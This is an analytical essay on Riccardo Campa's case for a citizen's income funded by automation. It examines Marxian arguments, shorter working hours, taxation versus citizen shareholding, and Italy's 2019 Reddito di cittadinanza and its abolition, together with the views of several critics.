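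Campa began with the position of young people, which is still poor. Their unemployment rate was 18.4% in June, according to Istat's *Employment and unemployment (provisional data)* (2026), and 21.8% in October, more than three times the overall rate. Fewer people aged 15 to 24 had jobs than a year earlier. These totals do not show why, and youth unemployment was high in Italy long before companies began to use AI.

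### Research on AI and the end of work

Academic research mostly rejects the idea that work is ending, but much of it is too old to settle the question for AI. Aliende and Franco (2025), in *Labor in the Age of Automation*, reviewed the debate that followed Rifkin's book. Of the eleven heavily cited articles they examined closely, three largely agreed with Rifkin and the rest mostly disagreed. They selected works by citation count in January 2024, which favours older research, and the median publication year of the 31 works on their full list was 2017.

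Istat's totals are recent enough, but they are too broad to show whether AI has reduced the hiring of young office workers. Employment among people aged 25 to 34 rose over the year to October 2026, according to the release in imgpress. But the figure combines all occupations, so growth in shops, hospitals or building sites could offset a fall in office hiring. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar companies, occupations or places that adopted it to different degrees, as Dottori did for robots.

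## Who should own the gains: class, working hours and citizen's income

Even if machines never reduce total employment, it still matters who receives the income they produce. In *Workers and Automata*, Campa complains that the usual quarrel over technology ignores this. Luddites want to get rid of the machines, and their opponents call anyone who links machines to unemployment a Luddite. Campa calls them "two faces of the same coin" because both focus on the machine and ignore the economic system that determines who gains from it.

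Campa takes his alternative from Marx, whose view he sums up in *Technological Growth and Unemployment* as "technology is good, the system is bad". A person can hold a milder version of this view without being a revolutionary. Campa quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who observed in 2013 that the share of American income going to wages had fallen sharply since about 2000. Krugman wanted a guaranteed minimum income, but he did not want fewer machines or the end of capitalism. This part of Campa's case does not depend on mass unemployment, because income can shift from wages to profits even when nearly everyone has a job.

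### Marx on the people who wait

The 2017 article on Marx explains how machines can harm even workers who keep their jobs. Marx called the unemployed a "reserve army of labour", because employers can draw on them when business is good and their presence holds wages down. Campa retells Marx's example of farmers who lost labourers to the army, the railways, factories and mines. Wages rose, and economists expected better-paid labourers to have more children until labour was plentiful again. The farmers could not wait sixteen years for those children to grow up, so they bought machines, and soon there were too many labourers.

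Marx also described what Campa calls "technological underemployment". Suppose an employer sets the hourly wage so that the usual 60-hour week pays exactly what a family needs to live. Pay falls in proportion to hours, so a worker who is offered only 30 hours has a job but earns half of what the family needs. Marx blamed this partly on labour law and partly on competition from machines.

Campa thinks Marx's most distinctive step was to treat the suffering caused by unemployment, even temporary unemployment, as a fact that economic theory must include. One of his examples is the London slump of 1866–1867, when a newspaper found 15,000 workers and family members without any income. About 3,000 were skilled mechanics, and after more than six months they had used up their savings. But that slump followed a banking panic, so it shows the effects of unemployment and is only weak evidence about machines.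 The English hand-loom weavers are a better example, because power looms destroyed their trade over several decades. Some of them lived with their families on twopence-halfpenny a day.

In *Workers and Automata*, Campa also writes that the ruling classes treated automation as merely "technical" as long as robots replaced factory workers. He imagines Marx saying that the bourgeoisie discovers an "ethical" problem once a robot can replace the manager, the doctor or the teacher. He offers little evidence for this claim. The newspaper article he is discussing does raise the ethics of robots, but its main example is who should pay when a robot injures someone.

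### Fewer hours in one country

Campa proposes combining more automation, shorter working hours and a citizen's income, and he expects each to help the others. Shorter hours with no loss of pay make labour more expensive, which gives companies a reason to buy machines. A more automated economy is more competitive and can pay its citizens a larger "social dividend". He also quotes the slogan "Working less means work for all", which is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. Shorter hours spread work around only if companies hire people to make up the lost hours. If they buy machines instead, the shorter week creates no jobs, so people need the citizen's income.

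Campa calls shorter hours "suicidal" for a country acting alone, at least until its companies employ so few people that their threat to leave no longer matters. Some arithmetic supports this exception. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25%. If wages are 40% of a company's costs and it still needs the same number of hours, its total costs rise by 10%. If wages are only 2%, they rise by 0.5%, which gives the company little reason to move.

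However, a company without workers can still move its machines and profits abroad. Under Campa's plan the whole population would live on those profits, so companies could again threaten to leave, and their departure would reduce public revenue. His solution is a partly closed economy, which requires enough energy and the country's own scientists and research institutions. He calls the closed period "painful but necessary" and expects other nations to face the same problem and adopt the same solution, after which borders could reopen.

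By his own account, Italy imports its digital technology and spends little on research, so it does not meet these conditions. It also belongs to the European Union, which sets tariffs for all its members, so it could not close its economy without leaving. The reply therefore works for a large, inventive country that has already automated, or for a bloc such as the EU acting together, but it leaves open how an Italian government could begin, whether in 2014 or in 2026.

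### Taxes or shares

Campa considers paying everyone an income either by taxing the automated industries or by giving every citizen shares in them. He found the second idea in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where Moravec credits it to James Albus, head of automation at the American National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus suggested giving all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries, and most people would live on the dividends.

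In theory, taxing profits and giving citizens shares can provide the same income. Let P be the yearly profit of the automated industries and N the number of citizens. A tax at rate t pays each person t × P/N. If citizens own a fraction s of the shares and the companies pay out all their profit, each person receives s × P/N. With a profit of €200 billion, 50 million citizens, and t or s equal to 50%, each person receives €2,000 a year under either method.

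Because voters would set the tax, Campa fears that it could ruin the companies. A government that did not control its central bank could then lack the money to rescue or buy them. If citizens were shareholders instead, their income would depend on how the companies performed, so Campa expects that they would take more interest in choosing good managers than in choosing good members of parliament.

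This contrast is weaker than he makes it. Tax revenue falls when profits fall, so voters also have a reason to keep the companies healthy. Citizen-shareholders could demand large dividends and leave too little for investment. Moravec accepted that some people would "squander their birthright". If people may sell their shares, a few buyers could own the industries again, but a ban on sales makes the shares much like a public pension.

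Share ownership has an advantage that Campa overlooks. A company that moves abroad still owes its shareholders their dividends, while the government it leaves may lose the tax. The hard part is acquiring the shares. Moravec himself relied on taxation. The American social security system would pay out corporate taxes from robot industries as pensions, and the government would gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". In Albus's later plan, according to a notice from his publisher (iUniverse Reviews' *Path to a Better World*, 2013), the government would grant people credit that they had to invest in capital assets.

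By 2017 Campa had moved towards the tax-funded version. In *Automation, Education, Unemployment*, he calls a universal basic income the "social-democratic" answer and probably the only one that would save capitalism from a possible collapse, because companies need customers. In *L'ultimo seguace del fordismo* (2019), the philosopher Giovanni Mari doubts that handing out money guarantees those customers, since Keynes had already shown that people may save extra money instead of spending it. The objection applies less to the poor, who usually have to spend what they get, but a universal income would also go to people comfortable enough to save it.

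### Does collective science justify an equal income?

Campa also argues that people have a right to the money. He writes that science and technology are collective products of many minds in different places and periods, a view of knowledge he calls "epistemic communalism". A Japanese company, for example, could not build a quantum computer without the ideas of Democritus, Galileo and Leibniz. He adds that taxpayers fund much research, and that it would be unfair to tax workers to fund discoveries that put them out of work.

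The argument counts against the idea that a robot's owner has earned everything the robot produces. But it leaves open how much of the product comes from shared knowledge and how much from the company's own investment and risk, so it supports some redistribution but no particular amount. Campa also acknowledges that people already receive part of the gain when machines make goods cheaper.

It also doesn't follow that everyone should get the same amount, since the point about taxes could equally justify compensation for displaced workers, or better schools and hospitals. There is a reasonable case for equal shares in inherited knowledge, because nobody alive created it and nobody can measure each ancestor's contribution. But that is a further premise, and it gives no reason to limit the income to citizens, as Campa does. Democritus was Greek, Galileo Italian and Leibniz German. If their ideas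 give an Italian a claim on a Japanese computer, they give a Kenyan the same claim.

### Income without work

Emmanuele Massagli, president of the Italian labour-studies association ADAPT, accepts the economic reasoning behind a citizen's income but rejects the policy. In *Il reddito senza lavoro è un inganno travestito da solidarietà* ("Income without work is a deception disguised as solidarity", Bollettino ADAPT, 2017), he explains why rich companies might favour it. They gain whenever the extra tax is lower than the wages they save, and the payments keep people buying and prevent unrest. He objects on cultural grounds, arguing that replacing a job with a cheque assumes people work only for pay and discards a long Jewish and Christian tradition in which work is central to a person's dignity. On this view, Campa's remedy would serve the interests of the people he wants to restrain.

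Campa agrees that work is more than a way to earn money. People also work to meet others, learn, achieve things and, "we may like it or not", gain power over one another. He therefore calls "the end of work" an exaggeration. He expects people with a basic income to turn hobbies into small businesses, and employees to resist bad treatment because they have another source of money. Employers could then less easily use the reserve army of unemployed workers to frighten employees, who could afford to leave.

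Campa still takes the risk of idleness seriously. He cites the nineteenth-century novelist Ippolito Nievo, who imagined a future in which robots did all the work and people spent their time on narcotics and sex with beautiful robots. Campa worries that less pleasure-loving countries might attack such a society, and he suggests permanent civil and military training for a few hours a week.

There is limited evidence on whether a citizen's income makes people stop working. Campa pointed to a Finnish plan to pay 2,000 people €560 a month from 2017 and extend the scheme if it worked. Finland ran the trial for two years and did not extend it. *Verso il reddito di base* (Serino, Gobetti and colleagues, 2021) cites the official results, which showed small effects on employment. Recipients also had better mental wellbeing and felt more economically secure. These results count against the fear that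 people stop working once they receive the money. But €560 a month is little to live on in Finland, and people who know that a payment will end have good reason to keep looking for a job.

Campa also asks why the "irreplaceable" workers who supervise and maintain the robots should go on working while others are free. His first answer is to pay them a salary on top of the citizen's income, which would also raise their status. This is a conventional solution, and workable as long as the taxes that fund the citizen's income leave enough of the salary to make the job worthwhile. His alternative is compulsory service in which all citizens share the supervision for a few hours a week. That might work for watching a warehouse, but few people would want someone on compulsory service to be in charge of a surgical robot.

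Other critics reject the link between robots and a basic income. An article on a London School of Economics blog argues that there is no credible evidence of future technological unemployment, and that full employment is possible if governments stop the owners of assets from restricting investment. Verso Books' *The division of labour in the techno-populist age* presents a related argument by Aaron Benanav, who blames the shortage of jobs on decades of too much factory capacity and too little investment. The Italian research on robots, which found no significant effect on total employment, supports these critics. If Campa gave up his forecast of technological unemployment, he could still argue that the gains are unfairly shared, but he would lose his reason for preferring a universal income to the older remedies.

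### From the robots to the 2019 law

The Five Star Movement used much the same reasoning as Campa. Ciprini, one of its deputies, wrote on the blog of party co-founder Beppe Grillo that displaced workers could no more expect jobs building machines than horses could have expected jobs in car factories. She wanted to separate income from employment. She argued that security would make people more enterprising, just as drivers who feel protected take more risks. The comparison with drivers is ingenious, but it doesn't prove her claim.

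Davide Casaleggio, who ran the party's online platform, predicted that by 2054 people would spend 1% of their lives working. Someone who works 1,700 hours a year for 40 years now spends about 9% of an 83-year life at work. At the same annual hours, 1% would mean a career of little more than four years. In the interview, as reported in Blitz Quotidiano's *Casaleggio*, he described the citizen's income both as support for employment through training and as "a first step" towards sharing companies' productivity gains.

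The party's 2013 bill provided a minimum income for people in need, although Campa wrote in 2017 that the party had proposed "the same idea" as an unconditional income for all. The bill would have cost about €14 billion a year, according to Bronzini (2019), in *La campagna denigratoria nei confronti della legge sul reddito di cittadinanza*. Divided among Italy's roughly 50 million adults, that is €280 each per year, too little for an income for all. The bill came four years before *La società degli automi*, so the party did not get the proposal from the book.

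According to Giuseppe Bronzini, a jurist who supports basic income, the benefit's supporters at first spoke of automation and freedom from want, but as the law took shape they increasingly presented it as a way to find people jobs, with "anti-sofa rules" against the supposedly lazy. The law describes the benefit as a fundamental measure of "active labour policy".

| | Campa's citizen's income | Reddito di cittadinanza, 2019 |
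|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Every citizen | Poor households that meet limits on income and property and a ten-year residence rule |
| Work conditions | None, apart from a possible civil service | Recipients who can work must accept suitable job offers |
| Main purpose | To share the gains from automation | To relieve poverty and help people into work |
| Scale | Enough for everyone to live on | About €7 billion a year, or an average of €520 a month per household |

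Paying 50 million adults the Finnish sum of €560 a month would cost €336 billion a year before any savings on other benefits, 48 times the budget of the Italian scheme. Bronzini still defends using the same name for both kinds of payment, because both are meant to support a free and dignified life and one might grow into the other. Serino and colleagues called for that change in 2021. During the pandemic, campaigners had asked for the benefit to be widened and its conditions dropped, but the government chose temporary payments for particular groups.

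### What the benefit did

At the end of 2019 the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, claimed that the benefit had reduced absolute poverty by 60%. Bronzini thinks this is plausible, reasoning that about 5 million people were in absolute poverty, about 2.5 million received the money, and some of the rest owned too much to qualify. But this counts everyone who received the benefit, many of whom could have stayed poor. Istat gives a lower and more useful estimate in its annual report for 2022, which says that income support in 2020, mainly this benefit and a temporary emergency income, kept about a million people out of absolute poverty.

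The effect on employment is less clear. Critics pointed to the small number of recipients who signed job contracts. Bronzini replied that more than 60% of recipients had no obligation to look for work, because they already had jobs, were in training, cared for small children or could not work. Job centres were also still recruiting, with plans to go from 8,000 staff to 20,000. He added that a minimum income cannot create jobs that do not exist. Counting contracts would not measure the benefit's effect on employment, because without it some recipients would have found work anyway and others might have looked harder.

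Giorgia Meloni's government abolished the Reddito di cittadinanza from January 2024. A critic in the online magazine Doppiozero accused the benefit's opponents of making its abolition a priority and abandoning the poor. The main replacement, the Assegno di inclusione, goes to poor households that include a child, a disabled person, someone aged 60 or over, or a person in the care of social services. Other poor adults can receive a smaller, temporary payment while they attend training. A single forty-year-old who loses a job to a machine and runs out of unemployment benefit and savings is therefore offered training, the remedy Campa trusts least.
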